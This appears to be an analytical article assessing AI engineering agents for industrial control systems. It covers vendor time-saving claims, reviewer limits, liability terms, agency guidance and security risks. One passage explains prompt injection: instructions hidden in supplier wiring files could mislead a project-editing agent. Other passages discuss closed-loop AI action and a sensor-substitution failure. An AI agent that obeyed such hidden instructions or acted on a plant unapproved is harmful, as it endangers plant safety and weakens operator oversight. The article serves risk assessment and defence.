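Two cases include times. Siemens says that Prism Systems, an American company, cut the process of creating, changing and importing SCL code "to seconds". It does not say how long the process took before, and seconds would not be enough time to review the control logic. At an unnamed builder of car production lines, new engineers reportedly learned their way around a project in days instead of weeks because they could ask the agent questions. This may be one of the more valuable uses, but nobody can check the claim without the company's name or the number of engineers.

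In the April announcement, the strategy chief of CASMT, a Chinese company that builds production lines for electric-vehicle parts, praised the agent's work on "our EMB (electromechanical braking) line". Siemens' *Automation made easy with AI-assisted engineering*, however, describes a scaled-down demonstration machine that condenses the functions of 30 to 50 workstations into one. CASMT built it with help from Siemens' engineers. The first version took just under two months, followed by a few weeks of redesign. Siemens does not estimate how long the machine would have taken without the agent.

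Busch and Bienert reported hundreds of customers in more than 30 countries by August 2026, and Siemens says that paid licences more than tripled between July and October. Siemens does not give the starting number, which may have been small because the agent was only three months old in July. TIA Portal has more than 600,000 users, so growth from 200 licences to 600 would reach about 0.1 per cent of them, while growth from 20,000 to 60,000 would reach about 10 per cent.

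### Engineers against the clock

Independent studies that time engineers are rare. The closest is *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), which covers four experienced robot programmers at AKE Technologies, a German automation company. The programmers did six kinds of everyday task on two days eight weeks apart, once with an AI agent and once without. They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent, compared with 14 of 21 without it. The team lead also rated the agent-assisted solutions lower on average for function, code quality and readability, though he knew which solutions were agent-assisted.

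The programmers asked the agent for every change, down to adding a comma. Each time, it rewrote large parts of the code and drifted away from versions that had been nearly right. The agent did well at writing the movements in both directions between every pair of positions in a set. The programmer with the most AI experience finished that task in 15 minutes on the second day, after taking 18 minutes to do a similar one by hand on the first.

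These results do not transfer directly to Siemens' product. AKE programs ABB robots rather than PLCs. Its customers' data are confidential, so the agent ran on a local open model, GPT-OSS 120B, which is well behind the best models of 2026. The programmers had little practice with the agent, which could not see the simulated robot. But the one success fits the vendors' better claims, because filling in thousands of similar sensors and valves from a spreadsheet is also repetitive, well-specified work.

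The study also gives a reason to distrust testimonials. On the second day, the three remaining programmers finished one task in nine with the agent. Afterward they still rated it 3.3 out of 5 for speeding up their work, slightly better than neutral, and wanted to keep using it. If Siemens or Schneider got its percentages by asking pilot customers how much time they saved, the true figures could be quite different.

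Tu and colleagues at Midea and KUKA give a more favourable figure, citing their companies' internal project reports, which show an average cut of 45 per cent in PLC development time. They estimate that programming and debugging a typical custom project takes about one person-month, so the saving would be roughly nine working days. They do not say how many projects the reports covered or how the baseline was set. One engineer praised the agent for finishing the code for an urgent job in a day, but the team had not yet tried that code on site.

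### Half the coding is not half the project

Even a real 50 per cent saving on coding time cuts a project's total hours by much less, because coding is only part of the work. In a hypothetical project of 1,000 hours, of which engineers spend 300 writing control logic, halving the coding time would save 150 hours, or 15 per cent of the total.

| Hours | Without AI | Coding halved | Coding halved, review up by a fifth |
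|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Writing control logic | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Review and testing | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| Commissioning on site | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 890 |
| Saving | | 15% | 11% |

Even if the agent wrote all the logic instantly, the saving would be only 30 per cent. If one faulty interlock reached the site and occupied three engineers for two eight-hour days, the 11 per cent saving would drop to about 6 per cent.

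The saving also depends on the baseline. Siemens compares its agent with "manual workflows", but many engineers already reuse existing code. In Control Design's *Artificial intelligence assistants help programmers ease the coding load* (2025), Pradeep Paul of E Tech Group, an integrator that builds control systems for other companies, says that the company's code library typically covers about 80 per cent of a project's requirements. If such a library had already cut the 300 hours of writing to 100, halving the remaining writing time would save 50 hours out of 800, or about 6 per cent.

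The vendors could fairly reply that their tools do more than write logic, and so save time in other rows of the table. Commissioning may be the most promising of these. If simulation caught enough errors beforehand to cut commissioning time by a fifth, it would save 50 hours. Rockwell makes this argument for its combination of code generation and simulation, but no vendor has published a measurement of the time saved.

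### The shortage of engineers

All four vendors justify these tools partly by a shortage of skilled workers. When Rockwell Automation announced its work with Microsoft in 2023, it presented this shortage as the biggest challenge for industry. *Schneider, Microsoft launch industrial copilot* (Payne, 2025) describes Schneider's tool as an answer to the same problem, and Honeywell points to the knowledge lost as workers retire. Siemens' AI chief, Vasi Philomin, calls automation engineering a bottleneck. If that is right, even a modest time saving is worthwhile, because projects would otherwise wait for an engineer.

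Whether the tools relieve the bottleneck depends on which engineers are scarce. In Tech Briefs' *Agentic AI Moves from Hype to Reality in Automation Engineering*, Siemens product manager Girish Arunagiri compares the agent to a "junior programmer" who takes over the grunt work. Siemens says the scarce engineers are the experienced ones, and that the agent lets them review output rather than build from scratch.

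The agent saves a senior engineer time if that engineer used to write the logic personally. But if a junior wrote it and a senior checked it, the agent replaces the junior, and the senior has as much to check as before. ABB's researchers allowed 43 minutes to review each section. At that rate a senior engineer can review about 11 sections in an eight-hour day, whoever wrote them, and generating sections faster only adds to the number waiting for review.

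The tools may be better at spreading skill than at replacing it. An agent that explains undocumented logic can supply some of what a retired colleague knew, if someone checks the explanation against the code. Paul says that younger engineers at E Tech Group generate code with Rockwell's tool, compare it with the company's own library and work out why one version is better. This way, they still learn to judge control logic. A company that used the agent to hire fewer junior engineers would save money now but have fewer qualified reviewers in ten years.

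## Are the safeguards enough for the pace of the rollout?

All four vendors base their safety case on a person checking what the AI produces. Siemens says that engineers review every result from its PCS 7 agent, and that changes reach production only after the plant's usual testing and approval. Siemens also keeps the agent separate from the running plant.

### What the vendors promise

The vendors also try to reduce the number of mistakes that reach the reviewer. Schneider Electric describes layers of guardrails based on validated code libraries, coding rules, hardware limits and knowledge of the customer's application. Siemens' PCS 7 agent compares its charts with the engineering data and the customer's standards, verifies signal addresses and flags missing connections. Such checks should catch a wrongly copied alarm limit, but not a wrong limit in the spreadsheet or an `AND` where the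 plant needs an `OR`.

Rockwell Automation promises in its manual that conversations with its copilot are not used to train Rockwell's models or those of Azure OpenAI. In the presentation *Engineering Copilot TIA*, Siemens data analyst Isoketo (2026) says that Siemens processes customers' input to answer their questions but does not keep it in the cloud.

A vendor can promise not to train on customers' data and still store it. Rockwell stores the chat history of its Core users between sessions unless they clear it. It also fine-tuned its small on-site model on data from the same copilot. That data may have been only documentation and test examples, but a buyer should ask whether it included customers' conversations.

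Honeywell offers the strongest safeguard on where the AI runs, since Experion Cognition runs entirely on site. Rockwell has announced its small model for on-site use too. Schneider's tools use Microsoft's cloud. Siemens' copilot for TIA Portal needs a stable internet connection, according to *Siemens engineering Copilot*, Antomatix's summary of the manual. The summary describes a set-up in which the customer runs its own Azure OpenAI model, but Siemens also offers the copilot as a managed service and supplies the AI and cloud infrastructure itself. All About Industries mentions an on-premises model for the wider Industrial Copilot range.

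### Safety programs and liability

Rockwell sets the clearest limit on safety programs. Its copilot can explain safety-related code but cannot change it. Honeywell's Experion has no access to the safety controller by default. Schneider refers to safety standards without naming any.

These limits protect the separate safety system but not interlocks in the ordinary program, such as the fourth line of the water tank's logic, which shuts the valve above 90 per cent. Rockwell's copilot could rewrite that line unless the plant had put it in the safety program. Many rules that protect equipment or product are in ordinary logic, so before a plant lets an AI tool edit the project, it has to decide which of them need more protection.

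If a generated interlock fails, the customer is likely to bear the cost. Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use* (September 2025) makes the customer "solely responsible" for checking that the output is accurate and complete. As far as the law allows, Siemens gives no warranty that the output is accurate or suitable and accepts no liability for inaccuracies. The terms do not name Eigen or the TIA Portal copilot, but they cover services that Siemens identifies as using AI. A large customer may have negotiated better terms.

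Such disclaimers are common in software, but Siemens' fits poorly with its claim that its agent validates its own work, because the company accepts no financial liability for that validation. Rockwell warns in its manual that the copilot may give inaccurate information and tells users to verify answers in the online help. An engineer can look up an error code there, but not whether the acid should stop at 90 per cent.

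### What nine agencies asked for

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives voluntary advice to owners of critical infrastructure. CISA wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies thank BP and several security companies for contributing, but none of the four vendors.

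The agencies' firmest statement, on functional safety, is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods.

The agencies also sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard ranking of a plant's systems by their distance from the physical process. Sensors and valves are at level 0, controllers at level 1, operator screens at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3, and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where the models might work on data exported from the plant.

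The vendors have brought language models closer to the process than that. Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider put them in the software used to program level 1. Honeywell runs its small language model on level 3 servers, and Control Global reports that it can also run at level 2. This does not breach the guidance, because it describes typical and possible uses, and the agencies expect vendors to add AI for "engineering and modifying control". But the agencies' cautions about active control apply more to these products than to a chatbot in head office.

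The agencies tell owners what to demand from vendors, but the vendors' products only partly meet those demands. One demand is for an off switch, and Automation World's *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks* reports that users of the TIA Portal copilot can enable or disable its functions.

| Agencies' demand | Closest offers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A human in the loop for active control | Siemens: engineers approve results. Honeywell: operators can pause and review actions | Experion Cognition also allows automatic action |
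| Details of the AI and where its models run | Rockwell and Schneider name Microsoft's Azure; Rockwell also names Nemotron | Siemens named no model supplier when it launched Eigen |
| Operation on site, without constant internet access | Honeywell's Experion Cognition; Rockwell's small model | Siemens' TIA Portal copilot needs a connection |
| Control over switching AI features off | Siemens' copilot functions; Rockwell's copilot has no project access until the user enables it | Siemens' statement concerns the copilot, not Eigen |
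| Notice when the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice | General accuracy warnings from Siemens and Rockwell | No promise of such notices in Siemens' AI terms or Rockwell's copilot manual |
| A clear policy on data use | Rockwell: no training on conversations. Siemens: copilot input not kept in the cloud | Siemens' AI terms allow it to use aggregated information derived from customer content |

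The demand for notices may matter most, because a vendor with hundreds of customers will see a recurring mistake long before any single plant does. If the model often reverses the priority of two alarms, every customer needs to know, including those whose reviewers have already approved such code.

### Acting on behalf of the operator

Honeywell's Experion Cognition is the hardest case. Honeywell says the platform can "proactively act on behalf of the operator" and increase the operator's scope of responsibilities. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), Honeywell's Graeme Laycock describes a milder system that explains what it has found and makes changes that the user has approved. He says the user can pause it and review its proposed actions, and that "the operator is still in control". But Colin Hams, who manages the product, presented it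 as capable of closed-loop action, meaning it can change a process value without waiting for a person.

The two descriptions are compatible if plants can choose how much to automate, and Hams gives a reasonable defence of automatic operation, which is that the plant's experts verify each situation in advance. Ordinary control logic works in much the same way. An engineer approves the water tank's interlock once, and the controller then shuts the valve without further approval.

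Experts can verify a fixed rule more fully than a machine-learning system. They can read the rule "above 90 per cent, shut the valve" and test it at 91. When machine learning flags a sensor as having drifted, they can approve the response but cannot list every pattern of readings that will trigger it.

Suppose the tank is 85 per cent full, but the system wrongly flags its working sensor as having drifted and substitutes a calculated level of 35 per cent. The valve opens because 35 is below 40. If the calculated level stays low, the interlock does not act, because it uses the same false number. The tank overflows unless an operator notices or a safety system with its own sensor shuts off the flow. Careful engineers would keep the interlock on the raw signal, or limit how far a calculated value may differ from the measured one. Honeywell says the system maintains "every critical safeguard"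 but has not published how substitution interacts with interlocks.

The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They do not ban it, but they tell owners to limit its use without a human in the loop and to ensure that a process can fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. Honeywell's design helps with the fallback because it isolates the AI layer from the core control system. But in the sensor example, someone has to notice that the substitute value is wrong before switching to the fallback.

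Honeywell also says the platform lets less experienced operators run plants as a veteran would. That is attractive when veterans are retiring, but inexperienced operators are less likely to know when to overrule the system. The more a plant relies on the platform to make up for inexperience, the less protection it gets from having an operator who can pause the system.

### Can reviewers catch plausible mistakes?

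A language model's mistakes are hard to find by reading because they look like competent work. Vendors reply that their tools do not invent logic freely. That is a good answer when the tool copies limits from a spreadsheet into a tested template, but a weaker one when it writes interlocks from a description, which is also where ABB's published results were weakest.

Reviewers may also become less careful after seeing hundreds of correct blocks. The agencies warn that reliance on AI can reduce human oversight. This could cancel out an improvement in the AI. In a hypothetical project, an early tool makes 10 faulty blocks and a wary reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, so one gets through. A better tool makes only 4, but the reviewer now trusts it and catches 60 per cent, so 1.6 get through on average, more than with the early tool. A company can measure how well its reviewers catch faults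 by inserting known ones into generated code.

Siemens can fairly reply that its customers still test everything before it goes live, but how much that helps depends on who writes the tests. Honeywell's Joe Bastone uses the term "Vibe Engineering" for a planned way to design controls by conversation. An engineer could ask for a fourth boiler modelled on the third, and the system would produce the control narratives, control strategies and operator screens, along with the test scripts. Bastone promotes this as needing much less time and expertise.

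If boiler 4 differs from boiler 3 in some way that the engineer forgets to mention, that difference could be missing from the narrative, the logic and the tests, and the logic would then pass the tests. Writing the shutdown tests independently, from the boiler's own data sheet, uses up some of the time saved and requires the expertise that Bastone says users will need less of.

Drafting an interlock cannot be clearly separated from making a safety decision. Formally, the engineer who approves the code makes that decision, but an engineer who approves it without understanding it in effect lets the model's output determine the outcome.

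Operators and engineers may also lose the ability to work without the tools. The agencies recommend that staff keep practising, for example by checking an AI's output against a separate vibration or temperature sensor, or against what they can see and hear. Honeywell says that experienced staff are leaving anyway, and that its system captures some of what they know in written instructions. Those instructions are useful, but someone who has only followed them may struggle when the system is down. Regular shifts or simulator sessions without the assistant would address this at modest cost.

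### Plant designs and new ways in

The agencies single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information as data that remain valuable to attackers for years. Engineering assistants work with this material. After a leak, a refinery cannot change its shutdown logic as easily as it can change a password.

The vendors' data promises reduce this risk, but a promise about training does not protect data from a breach while a cloud service processes or stores them. The Siemens promise that Isoketo presented in January 2026 covers the TIA Portal copilot and predates Eigen. For PCS 7, Siemens says customers keep ownership of their data, but ownership does not determine where the data go. Antomatix adds that users can turn on chat logging, and that the logs may contain sensitive information. An on-site model avoids sending designs to a cloud provider, but the plant must then secure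 the model and its records itself.

The tools could also give attackers a new way to influence engineering work. The agencies list prompt injection among the risks specific to AI. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Eigen takes in wiring files and device lists, which often come from outside suppliers. An agent that can edit a project might change it if misled in this way, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

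Running the model on site does not solve this, because a local model can read the same file. Human approval helps if the tool shows every change, including any the engineer did not ask for. Plants can also restrict what the tool may edit and keep a log that distinguishes its changes from people's, as the agencies advise.

Access to the engineering computer is another concern. According to Antomatix, Siemens' copilot runs with administrator rights on the same computer as TIA Portal and needs the internet. A plant that had kept that computer offline would have to open a connection. Siemens specifies the ports and addresses, so a company with capable IT staff can block everything else and keep the risk manageable. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant's network.

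According to press reports, official warnings about attacks on industrial systems in August and December 2026 concern controllers and computer networks. The reports do not describe an attack through any of the four vendors' AI tools or a flaw in one. That is limited reassurance, because the newest tools have been on sale for only a few months and customers may not disclose mistakes they catch themselves.

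### Standards and law

No functional-safety standard exempts AI-written code. IEC 61508 is the general standard, with IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 for machinery. IEC 61508 requires companies to justify their confidence in software tools whose output can end up in a safety program. That confidence is hard to justify for a model that may answer the same request differently each time, which is a good reason for Rockwell to keep its copilot out of safety code. The agencies note that AI systems may not meet the requirements for safety certification, and that existing technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office IT.

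The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, which under Article 6 include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An assistant that drafts ordinary code for an engineer does not obviously qualify, but a system that took over a safety function in a waterworks probably would. Siemens says in its terms that its AI services are not intended for high-risk uses, and it requires customers to notify it if they plan one.

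Two other EU laws deal with the products themselves. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to the authorities from September 2026. The authorities should then learn of serious security flaws sooner, but the Act does not require a vendor to report that its model tends to write bad interlocks.

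### The dispute about pace

Siemens launched Eigen four months after the agencies published their guidance, and had extended Eigen twice by the end of November. Many plants keep equipment for decades and change it only during planned shutdowns, so a plant could still be assessing one version when the next arrives.

Critics can point out that many plants are already poorly secured. In August 2026, US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens' S7 controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers were using AI to write attack software and looking for controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies judged that the attackers were mostly scouting and preparing. *Siemens PLC a Threat Target* (gHale, 2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food among the main targets.

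Brian Proctor, who heads the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig that AI has lowered the main barrier for attackers: "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He also said that most users of exposed controllers do not know about the exposure, because an outside supplier introduced it. A plant that has lost track of its existing connections is poorly prepared to add another for an AI assistant.

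On 5 December 2026, the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These reports strengthen the case against new internet connections and cloud storage of plant designs. They don't show that engineering assistants are unsafe, and they barely affect the case for an isolated, on-site tool.

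The vendors answer that current practice is not safe either. Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering* calls the retyping of device lists "manual, slow and error-prone". Hams says that human factors contribute to 40 per cent of abnormal situations and unplanned shutdowns, and that operators can actively follow only three to five items during an upset. These are good reasons to want help, but they do not show that the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it assists. A fair test would compare the number of faults that remain after review with and without the tool.

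A further argument is that engineers without an approved tool will paste their code into a general chatbot. Schneider says that early experiments with generic tools produced boilerplate unusable in real plants, because the models had no information about the hardware. Models have improved greatly since then, so engineers may now be more tempted to use general chatbots. An approved tool with agreed data terms, a change log and no access to safety code is clearly better than unrecorded use of a public one. This supports giving engineers an assistant soon, but it has no bearing on whether to let a system act in the control room.

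The NSA's (2025) summary of the joint guidance advises owners to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. A plant can easily apply that test to a drafting tool by trying it on an old project whose faults it already knows. To apply the test to automatic action, the plant would need months of records showing what the system would have done while operators remained in charge. Honeywell is cautious in its buildings business. Its technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu, told Lichtenberg that the company had not yet switched on the autonomous mode of Forge Cognition, and that people would probably stay in the loop for the next two to three years.
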